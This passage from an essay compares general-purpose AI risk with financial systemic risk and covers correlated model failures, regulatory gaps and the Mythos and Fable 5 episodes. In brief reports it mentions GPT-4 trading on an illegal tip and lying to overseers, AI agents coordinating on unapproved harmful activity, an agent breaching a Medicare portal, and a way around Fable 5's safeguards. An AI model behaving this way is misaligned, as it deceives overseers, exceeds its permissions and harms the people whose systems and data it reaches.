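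A bigger limitation is that these figures cover only pairs, while the ten-sector example is about everyone failing at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that how often pairs fail together does not determine how often all fail together. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as chance predicts, then all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never, with the same pairwise figures in both cases.

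Chen then measured joint failure directly and found that all 67 models in the pool, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A Gaussian copula, a formula that turns correlations between pairs into the probability of a joint event, predicted 2.3%. Banks used the same kind of formula for collateralised debt obligations, the securities AIG insured. Chen argues that in both cases, correlations that fit ordinary conditions are too low to account for the worst ones.

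Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by all 67 models. But Chen also found that all the models tested failed the same 7.9% of a set of coding tasks, and the same 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even more striking result, but it deserves less weight. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters all three models' errors and raises the correlation. Three models that answered "about 50%" to every question would have almost perfectly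 correlated errors. The models were also old by the time Spiro published.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how well a data-compression program could compress each pair's answers together, which shows how much structure the answers share. Pairs with less in common chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, although the relationship was modest (an average correlation of about −0.22). When five-model panels decided by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. That reduction is useful, but it is far less protection than is assumed in the left-hand column of the table.

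### When many employers use the same model

All of this evidence comes from test questions. Kim and colleagues came a little closer to real use by simulating a job market with real CVs, in which each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but using different models did not make the employers' decisions independent.

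Worries like this go back at least to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which models two competing firms that can each adopt the same algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the firms' own methods, but adopting it can do harm even if it never fails.

Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one however employers rank them. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

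Their first argument doesn't apply to joint failure, because the total number of medical or banking errors isn't fixed. Their second argument does apply, because when ten sectors share a model, only that model has to be inspected and repaired. This is an advantage of monoculture, provided that somebody has the authority to inspect the model.

### Contagion without contracts

In finance, losses spread between firms through contracts. AIG's trading partners were in danger because AIG owed them money. A hospital whose AI model fails does not owe a bank money as a result, so this channel has no direct counterpart in general-purpose AI.

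AI failures could spread in other ways, mostly because one system's output is another's input. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power grid or a telecoms network. If it failed, payments and trading could stop, turning a technical fault into a financial crisis. The example is hypothetical, and a failure of ordinary software would spread in much the same way.

Errors might also spread through people who take a model's advice. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' views, but Spiro could explain this by the crowd's general movement towards the right answer. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence either way.

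The evidence of a problem with safeguards is stronger. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A bank that uses one model to check another may therefore have less protection than it thinks. Strictly, this is another case of common exposure, but it affects the check meant to stop errors from spreading.

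### Runs and fire sales, where AI does the trading

AI can certainly play a part in runs and fire sales when banks and funds use it to manage their money. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have done the most to work out how. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe four channels through which AI could destabilise finance:

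- *Malicious use.* AI helps people exploit the system. The authors expect the commonest culprits to be employees of financial firms who stay just within the law, though criminals and hostile states could benefit too.
- *Misinformation.* Users come to trust AI on routine matters and then rely on it for rare ones, where it has little data to learn from. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43.
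- *Misalignment.* AI pursues its goals in ways its owner would not want. In one experiment they cite, researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers.
- *Market structure.* A few suppliers dominate, so their customers come to see risk in the same way and react alike, buying together in good times and selling together in bad ones.

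Their later work gives more attention to speed and to firms acting in step. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI worsens existing weaknesses in finance, namely heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and opacity. Their argument depends largely on strategic complementarities, which arise when each firm gains more from an action the more others take it. A bank that expects others to withdraw their money does best to withdraw first, and AI systems that observe one another's moves in the market can reach that decision very quickly.

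In a 2025 policy article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, the pair suggest that crises that once took days or weeks could now take minutes or hours. They also expect AI to smooth out small fluctuations while making extreme ones more likely and more severe. If they are right, a supervisor that judged the system by its day-to-day calm would underestimate the risk of a severe crisis.

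The argument is theoretical but has some historical support. Danielsson and Uthemann blame the stock market crash of 1987 and the losses of computer-driven funds in the summer of 2007 on trading programs that all sold as prices fell. Those programs were far simpler than today's AI, so the precedents show that automated selling can feed on itself, but not that AI would make it worse. The argument also concerns firms that already have debts to meet and assets to sell, so it gives no reason to expect a similar run in sectors such as education.

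### Depending on a few suppliers

Finance relies on some firms that nobody could replace quickly, such as the clearing houses that settle trades. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products is in a similar position. Danielsson and Uthemann expect few competitors to appear, because the leading models need scarce experts, data and huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI said training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. Cecchetti and colleagues rank concentration second among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI.

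A critical supplier can fail its customers by going offline or by continuing to run with a flaw. An outage is obvious within minutes and everyone affected knows the cause, but a hidden flaw is much harder for regulators to trace when oversight is divided among them.

Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that a financial authority using the same AI as the firms it supervises may not recognise misconduct that the AI recommended, a danger that reorganising agencies would not remove. They advise authorities to use different systems from those firms and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

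### Where the comparison breaks down

A supervisor can use a bank's balance sheet to work out how large a loss would use up its capital. There is no such figure for an AI model, because harms such as a wrong diagnosis, a stolen password and an unfair loan decision have no common unit of loss. Without one, a regulator can hardly tell a developer how large a buffer to hold. Much of what prudential supervisors do therefore has no obvious equivalent in AI.

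General-purpose AI also has nothing quite like a depositor run. Depositors rush to withdraw because the first in the queue get all their money and the last may get none. A hospital gains no such advantage by dropping a faulty model before other customers do. If all the customers switched to a rival on the same day, they might overload its computers, but their leaving would not make the fault worse. A depositor run, by contrast, can ruin a bank that was sound before the run began.

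General-purpose AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can stop a run because it can create the money that everyone is demanding, as the New York Fed did for AIG in a day, but no public body can produce a working model on demand. AI is easier to rescue in one respect, however, because a developer that still has an earlier version of a model can often restore it within hours, whereas a bank cannot take back its bad loans.

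Some of the worst harms people fear from AI do not require connections between firms. One person could use a capable model to mount a cyberattack while the model worked normally for everyone else. Models can also cause harm through their own actions. Tieman and Markou point to the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part. The agents' similarity may have made this worse, but the harm did not require firms to be linked through debts or customers. A regulator could apply the main lesson of 2008 by mapping every sector's dependence on every model and still miss such an event.

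Finally, AI changes faster than finance. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, an article from the business school INSEAD, notes that large banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive for 30 days, which gives governments time to coordinate. The article suggests that a serious AI crisis would need a response within a day. It also points out that finance has a long record of crises to learn from, while AI has none. The evidence on correlated errors also ages quickly. Developers have already replaced many of the models that Kim and colleagues tested in 2025, and the new ones may not fail together to the same degree.

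### What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but defines it differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

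The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Among other criteria, it considers a model's reach, which it presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

In finance, systemic risk arises from how firms are connected and what they hold in common. Mortgage securities were ordinary products that became dangerous because so many firms held or insured them. The EU AI Act starts with the capabilities of the individual model. A modest model that ten sectors depended on would worry a financial supervisor, but it would escape the Act's strictest duties unless the Commission designated it. A very powerful model would meet the Act's computing threshold from the start, even if it had few customers and no hospital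 or bank relied on it.

The Act's approach suits harms that can occur without interconnection, which finance's definition of systemic risk handles badly. It is less suited to common exposure, because an authority could examine every powerful model on its list and still not know which hospitals and banks depend on the same one. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that current AI rules, including the Act, focus on protecting individuals and limiting firms' legal liability, and may not go far enough on systemic risk in the financial sense.

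## Who oversees general-purpose AI now, and what the Mythos episode showed

The European Union's AI Office can order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market. No British authority has that power. The nearest American equivalent is export control. The Commerce Department used it in June 2026, and as a result Anthropic shut off its two newest models for nearly three weeks.

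Premise 3 is that governments have divided AI oversight by sector and that the divided bodies are missing risks that cross sectors. The first half describes Britain and the United States fairly well, but it leaves out their larger problem, which is that hardly anyone there has authority over the models themselves. The best test so far of the second half came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. Financial authorities reacted at once, but the developer's own warning had helped them.

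### Authority over uses and authority over models

| | Who oversees AI in use | Who deals with the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sector agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the banking regulators for banks | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement; the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, each in its own field | The AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement |
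| European Union | National authorities | The AI Office, which can demand documents, run tests, impose fines and order a withdrawal |

An American agency that regulates a single sector can usually influence a model only through the firms it supervises. A banking regulator can press a bank to stop using a chatbot, but it can't make the developer retrain the underlying model. The Federal Trade Commission can bring a case against a developer for unfair or deceptive practices, but generally only after they have occurred.

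The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the technical staff to test a model before release but no power to stop it from being released. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review process for advanced models and gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber risks. Some states have put duties on developers, and leading companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, but Congress has passed none of the bills that would let a federal agency block a dangerous model.

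Britain relies on its existing regulators to apply common principles within their own fields. Four of them, which cover competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has no powers of its own. Some members can act against a developer directly, but only on matters within their field. The data protection regulator, for example, could act if a company trained a model unlawfully on personal data. The AI Security Institute, a government body, checks models for dangerous capabilities in general. If it finds one, it can tell ministers, the developer and the public.

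Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise applications such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models inside them. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose and report serious incidents. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

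The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, kept this division but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe's oversight of models is therefore further along than its oversight of many sensitive uses, the reverse of what premise 3 predicts. But the AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after most of the events below.

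Britain and the United States both divide oversight among sector regulators, but the first problem in both countries is that these regulators lack authority over the developers of general-purpose AI. Merging them into one agency with the same powers would still leave developers mostly outside its jurisdiction.

### The first ten days of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of technology and finance companies that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Reuters reported that about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named publicly.

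According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury that same day to warn them. Regulators class all the banks that were invited as systemically important. The government was divided over Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about systemic risk and unrelated to that dispute.

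Other authorities followed quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and South Korea's financial supervisor met security officials from financial firms the following week. The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of two of its industry groups, and on 14 April its governor, Andrew Bailey, said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*.

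The first independent evidence on Mythos came from Britain's AI Security Institute on 13 April. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network but failed completely in a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that its simulations lacked active defenders, so the results do not show how the model would do against a well-guarded bank. According to Reuters, the British government told Anthropic in an open letter two days later that the institute had never assessed a model so capable at cyber offence.

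What each authority had to go on in April, and what it could do about it, varied a good deal:

| Authority | What it knew, and from whom | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Anthropic had talked to US officials before the release; banks had described their own weak points; on 14 April the Treasury was still seeking access to the model | Warn banks and examine their defences |
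| Bank of England | Anthropic's announcement and the AI Security Institute's published tests | Question banks and insurers about their preparations |
| Supervisors elsewhere in Europe | Mostly public information; senior officials knew of no European bank with access | Use their existing checks on cyber resilience |
| AI Security Institute | The model itself, from Anthropic | Test it and publish the results |

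The model's testers had no power over banks, and most authorities that did could not test it themselves. This split did little harm in April because the testers published their findings within a week. No one had to piece the danger together from scattered reports either, because it came from a single company, which had announced it.

### Who got the model

Supervisors had much more trouble getting banks access to Mythos, which many banks wanted so that they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The big American banks had little difficulty getting access. By mid-April the heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were telling analysts that their firms were using or testing it.

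British banks were still waiting for access on 29 May. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", Reuters reported. By then Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey also chairs (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). In mid-July only a handful of banks in Britain had access, most of them local arms of American lenders, the government's adviser on AI in banking told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Anthropic said it had begun giving the newer Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States.

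The Bank of England had full authority over British banks and a good idea of the danger, yet it could not get those banks the tool they wanted. Anthropic chose the first recipients, and later the American government had to approve. This too was a case of missing authority, but one that no reorganisation inside Britain could fix. In a speech on 14 July, Bailey renewed his call for a more cooperative American approach.

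The delay probably did less damage than the complaints suggest. Banks everywhere use many of the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so when a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in one of them, any bank that installs the fix benefits. A bank without access mainly lost the chance to check software it had written itself, although old banks have a lot of it.

### The guidance that left out generative AI

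On 17 April, ten days after the meeting at the Treasury, American banking regulators replaced their main guidance on "model risk", which dated from 2011. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model it relies on is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; letter SR 26-2) jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It mostly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

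A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

The exclusion of generative AI had little to do with that month's events, although it looks alarming next to them. The guidance covers models that banks use. The fear was that attackers would use Mythos against banks, and including generative AI in the guidance would not have made any bank harder to attack.

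It also removed less than it might seem, because the guidance isn't enforceable and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the duties that apply to everything they do. The agencies promised a request for information on the subject. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

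The footnote matters more for common exposure, the problem of many deployers relying on the same model. The agencies advise banks to consider their models together as well as individually, because models that share data, assumptions or methods could fail together. This is the right concern for general-purpose AI, but the advice covers only each bank's own models and now excludes those that different banks are most likely to have in common.

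The agencies also acknowledge that a bank buying a model from an outside supplier may not be shown the supplier's code, data or methods, but they still advise the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and performance. A supervisor who relies on the bank for information about the developer therefore sees only what the developer chooses to show its customers.

This is a mild case of unused authority, since the agencies could have written guidance on banks' use of generative AI but decided to wait. Waiting was defensible because detailed guidance on such a fast-changing technology could have been outdated within months. It would be harder to defend if the request for information never led to anything.

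### Were American supervisors giving up powers they had?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a broader accusation in a letter to Bessent on 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She said the administration was failing to use its authority and was weakening bank supervision just as the danger grew. The Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, and the federal cybersecurity agency had lost almost a third of its workforce.

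Warren's most specific point concerns the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice". Regulators can act against a bank for such a practice even where no particular rule applies, and the model-risk guidance expressly keeps this power. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to narrow the definition. Examiners would have to show that a weakness was likely to do material harm to a bank's finances, not just that such harm was "possible" or "plausible". Warren argued that likely harm is very hard to show for a security flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

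Warren is right that the two decisions interact. If regulators leave generative AI to their general powers and then shrink those powers, they could end up with less authority over it than either decision alone would suggest. But she was a political opponent making a case, and part of it was already out of date. She wrote that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access. The day before, the president had signed the executive order on advanced models, which Bessent had helped shape, according to Mueller.

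### Export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone.

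The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model, and the government has published much less of its own reasoning.

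On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means goods reaching people who are not allowed to have them. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI during the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

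This episode showed that the United States does have some authority over models, despite the claim that it has none. It used that authority three days after a release. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of its kind.

Export control is a poor tool for this purpose, however. It governs who may receive a product, while the worry about Fable 5 was what any user might do with it. The order did not apply to Americans, even criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from other users. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving them all. A regulator with broader legal power could have asked for a better filter and left the model running in the meantime, or suspended it for everyone if the danger was serious enough.

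It is also unclear how much the findings of government testers influenced the order. Anthropic says that the testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch. CAISI and the office that administers export controls are both in the Commerce Department. If the export office acted without the findings, the department had the same problem as Britain's Financial Services Authority had with Northern Rock, when information was not shared within the agency.

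Anthropic objected to the order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. A company may well prefer predictable rules to sudden orders, but it is unusual for a firm in this position to ask for authority that the government lacks.

### What the Financial Stability Board asked for

The FSB took up the concern in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August. In it, Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate danger from the newest AI models. He was particularly worried about attacks on the few technology suppliers that much of the financial system shares.

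The letter included ordinary advice from a financial regulator, that banks should expect to repair more flaws, more quickly, and should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026). But Bailey also wrote that "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority (quoted in Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). He said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

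The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks, financial supervisors and international bodies, and few of them have any say over how a developer releases a model. In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The result was more modest. In his next letter, of 12 October, Bailey introduced a finished set of sound practices for adopting AI responsibly and said that safe adoption would remain on the agenda in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

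Between August and October, the FSB turned from a problem outside its perimeter to a product inside it, which is a fairly clear case of missing authority. The August letter may still have been somewhat useful, because finance ministers can influence the rest of their governments. Bessent's part in the June executive order is an example.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

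No regulator seems to have had any of the evidence in the Medicare case during this delay of about three months, so a single Australian agency responsible for everything would have waited just as long. The 2008 delay was different because a second regulator already had the facts. The Federal Reserve grasped AIG's condition six months after another agency had downgraded it.

The gap was probably that no regulator had the power to make the developer report quickly. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which is little use if that organisation hasn't noticed the intrusion. A reporting duty on developers would help, but only once the developer knew what its agent had done.

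Anthropic told officials in advance about Mythos, a powerful product that it was handling carefully. The Medicare breach, by contrast, was simply embarrassing. Regulators who depend on voluntary disclosure can expect to hear about carefully handled products sooner than about embarrassing breaches.

### What the financial authorities added

Defenders of sector regulators can fairly cite the Mythos case in their favor. Finance had the most to lose from a sudden wave of cyberattacks, and its authorities met the heads of the most important banks on the day of the announcement, without a central AI regulator telling them to.

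They also knew things that an AI specialist would not. A tester could establish that Mythos was good at finding flaws, but not which flaws would halt the economy. According to Mueller, Bessent became more active in AI policy after financial institutions warned him about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, and the private alternatives can't handle that volume. Banks had been working with the Treasury and the Fed on backup arrangements for years, so officials could connect a general warning about software to a particular payment system.

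This is strong evidence against the second half of premise 3, at least for finance. The financial authorities saw a danger that reached well beyond their sector, and one of them then helped change AI policy for the whole economy.

Other sectors might not have responded as well. Finance has an official list of the firms whose failure would do the most harm, and many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington that week for their trade group's meeting. A health or education ministry would have to warn thousands of hospitals or schools, many with nobody in charge of security.

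Mythos was also an external threat, so each regulator could recognise it by asking what an attacker might do to the firms it supervised. A hidden flaw in a model that many sectors already use would involve no attacker and no announcement from the developer. Nothing between April and October 2026 tested whether regulators would notice such a flaw, and American banking supervisors have not yet written specific guidance on generative models, where it would be most likely to occur.

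## Regulatory arbitrage: how firms use differences between regulators

When oversight is divided, a firm can sometimes change its regulator, legal form or country to face lighter rules while taking the same risk, which is called regulatory arbitrage. A bank can change its regulator by swapping a national charter (its licence to operate) for a state one. It can also move loans into a separate company whose debts it still guarantees, or move its lending to countries with looser rules.

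If firms often exploit differences between regulators, the most lenient regulator ends up setting the standard for everyone. That would be an argument for merging agencies, since firms could still choose their regulator even if agencies shared information better. The argument requires evidence that regulators differ in practice, that firms move because of the difference, and that the risk stays the same after the move. There is good evidence from finance on each point, but seldom on all three at once.

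### Two supervisors for the same bank

A regulator that gives many bad ratings may be strict, or it may supervise weak banks. Because banks choose their charter, and with it their regulator, comparing the agencies' average ratings can't show which explanation is right.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a quirk of American law. Each state-chartered bank is supervised by a state agency and a federal one, which is the Federal Reserve for members of the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC for other banks. Under a 1994 law meant to cut red tape, the two agencies take turns leading the bank's examinations, which happen every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination ends in a "CAMELS" rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

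Federal and state examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the examiner can choose the other. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare each bank's ratings in federal years with its ratings in state years, using data on about 6,600 banks from 1996 to 2010. A bank has no reason to be in worse shape in federal years, so if its ratings are regularly worse in those years, the cause is very probably the supervisor.

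Federal supervisors made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades and state supervisors made 38%. The ratio is about 1.6 overall, 1.5 for the FDIC and 2.7 for the Federal Reserve, so the paper's description of federal downgrades as almost twice as frequent is generous. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so ratings tended to worsen in years when federal supervisors examined a bank and partly recover in years when state supervisors did. The gap was widest for the management rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

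Federal supervision also changed what banks reported:

| | Average | Change under a federal supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Nonperforming loans, as a share of all loans | 1.16% | +0.04 points |
| Return on assets | 0.96% | −0.02 points |
| Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16.1% | +0.07 points |

These effects are small, and the evidence for the rise in capital is statistically weak. But each supervisor had only about a year before the other took over. Some banks also began adjusting their figures in the six months before a federal visit, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

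The rotation study shows that regulators can apply identical rules differently. The fixed rotation made this measurable by preventing banks from choosing their regulator, so the result does not show arbitrage. The study's closest evidence of arbitrage is that more new banks set up or relocated in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. This is a correlation, and such states may have attracted banks for other reasons.

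### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' professional association, criticized an early version of the study in a public letter (CSBS, 2012). It said that state and federal examiners work together whichever agency leads, that they regularly discuss findings and ratings, and that the rating from a joint examination generally can't be attributed to one agency. It also complained that the paper opened with the failure of Washington Mutual, a bank no state had regulated.

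In Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said the alternation was largely a matter of whose letterhead was on the report. Bill Haraf, California's banking commissioner, said a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the study's authors, replied that such changes should not keep going in the same direction over 15 years.

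Seru's argument is stronger than George's. The cooperation George describes should make state and federal ratings more alike, so it can hardly explain why they differ. Joint examinations make it harder to tell which regulator was responsible for a rating, but the results hold when the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are the norm, are excluded.

The letter's best objection is that a harsher rating isn't necessarily correct. State examiners may know that a local downturn is temporary, or find a remedy that avoids closing a bank. Agarwal and colleagues answer with evidence that leniency is associated with later trouble. For example, banks whose federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared with their state ratings were more likely to end up in severe distress. They acknowledge that such patterns don't establish cause and effect.

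*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) comes closer to an answer by using the same rotation to find banks that happened to draw a stricter supervisor early in the 2008 crisis. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, about as much as the average bank's risk of failure (3.4%). Those failures happened about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund around 9% less relative to the banks' assets. The strictly supervised banks also lent less, including to businesses whose loans were defaulting less often.

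State leniency therefore did harm, but it also let some communities keep their bank and their credit for longer. Correia and colleagues also found that strictness lowered the capital banks reported, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that it raised it slightly. The findings probably differ because banks in the crisis had large hidden losses, and admitting them reduced reported capital. The strictly supervised banks also cut their dividends, so they probably kept more real capital than their accounts show.

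The letter was right to reject the claim in Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 draft that some of the leniency came from regulatory capture, meaning that supervisors had come to serve the banks they oversaw. The 2013 version found no support for corruption or "revolving doors" between agencies and banks as explanations. It put most weight on local unemployment, which made state supervisors softer, and some on poorly trained or inexperienced staff.

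### Banks that changed charter

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) studies banks that chose to change regulators. A bank that moves between a national and a state charter changes all the agencies that rate it. But regulators are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so banks that switch might get better ratings simply because they are sounder banks.

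Rezende got around this problem by using fees. The OCC, which supervises national banks, and most state agencies charge banks according to size, but their fee schedules have many kinks and jumps, so two similar banks can save very different amounts by switching. Rezende calculated the fee each bank would pay if only its size mattered, to isolate a reason for switching that was unrelated to the bank's soundness.

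After a switch, the chance of a poor rating (3 or worse) fell from 12% to nearly zero for national banks that took a state charter, and from 14% to nearly zero for state banks that took a national one. A simpler model, without the fees, estimated smaller falls, to about 5% and 4%. Rezende attributes most of the difference between the models to their mathematical form rather than the fees, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

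Rezende found that banks' ratings improved after they switched regulators, whichever direction they moved. This is consistent with regulators being generous to newcomers because most regulators are funded by fees from banks. A difference in strictness alone would not explain the result, since moving to the stricter regulator should then have made ratings worse. If regulators do favor newcomers, firms could gain from switching even between two equally strict agencies.

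Banks that had switched regulators in the past four years were also 173% more likely to fail than others with the same ratings, with a yearly chance of failure of 0.74% rather than 0.27%. Switching may not have caused those failures, but the higher failure rate suggests that the new ratings were too lenient.

Silverton Bank, for example, took a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, which the OCC had confirmed even though its own examiners had found significant weaknesses. Ten months later, the OCC's first full examination downgraded the bank to a 5, and it failed in 2009. Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006 and also failed in 2009, but its case looks more like a problem of information being split between regulators. An OCC official said the agency had not known of steps the previous regulators had taken in response to problems at the bank.

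Under federal guidance in place since 2009, a bank that switches regulators is expected to keep its old rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added further conditions for switching. Both measures make switching less rewarding without merging any agencies.

### Countrywide's move

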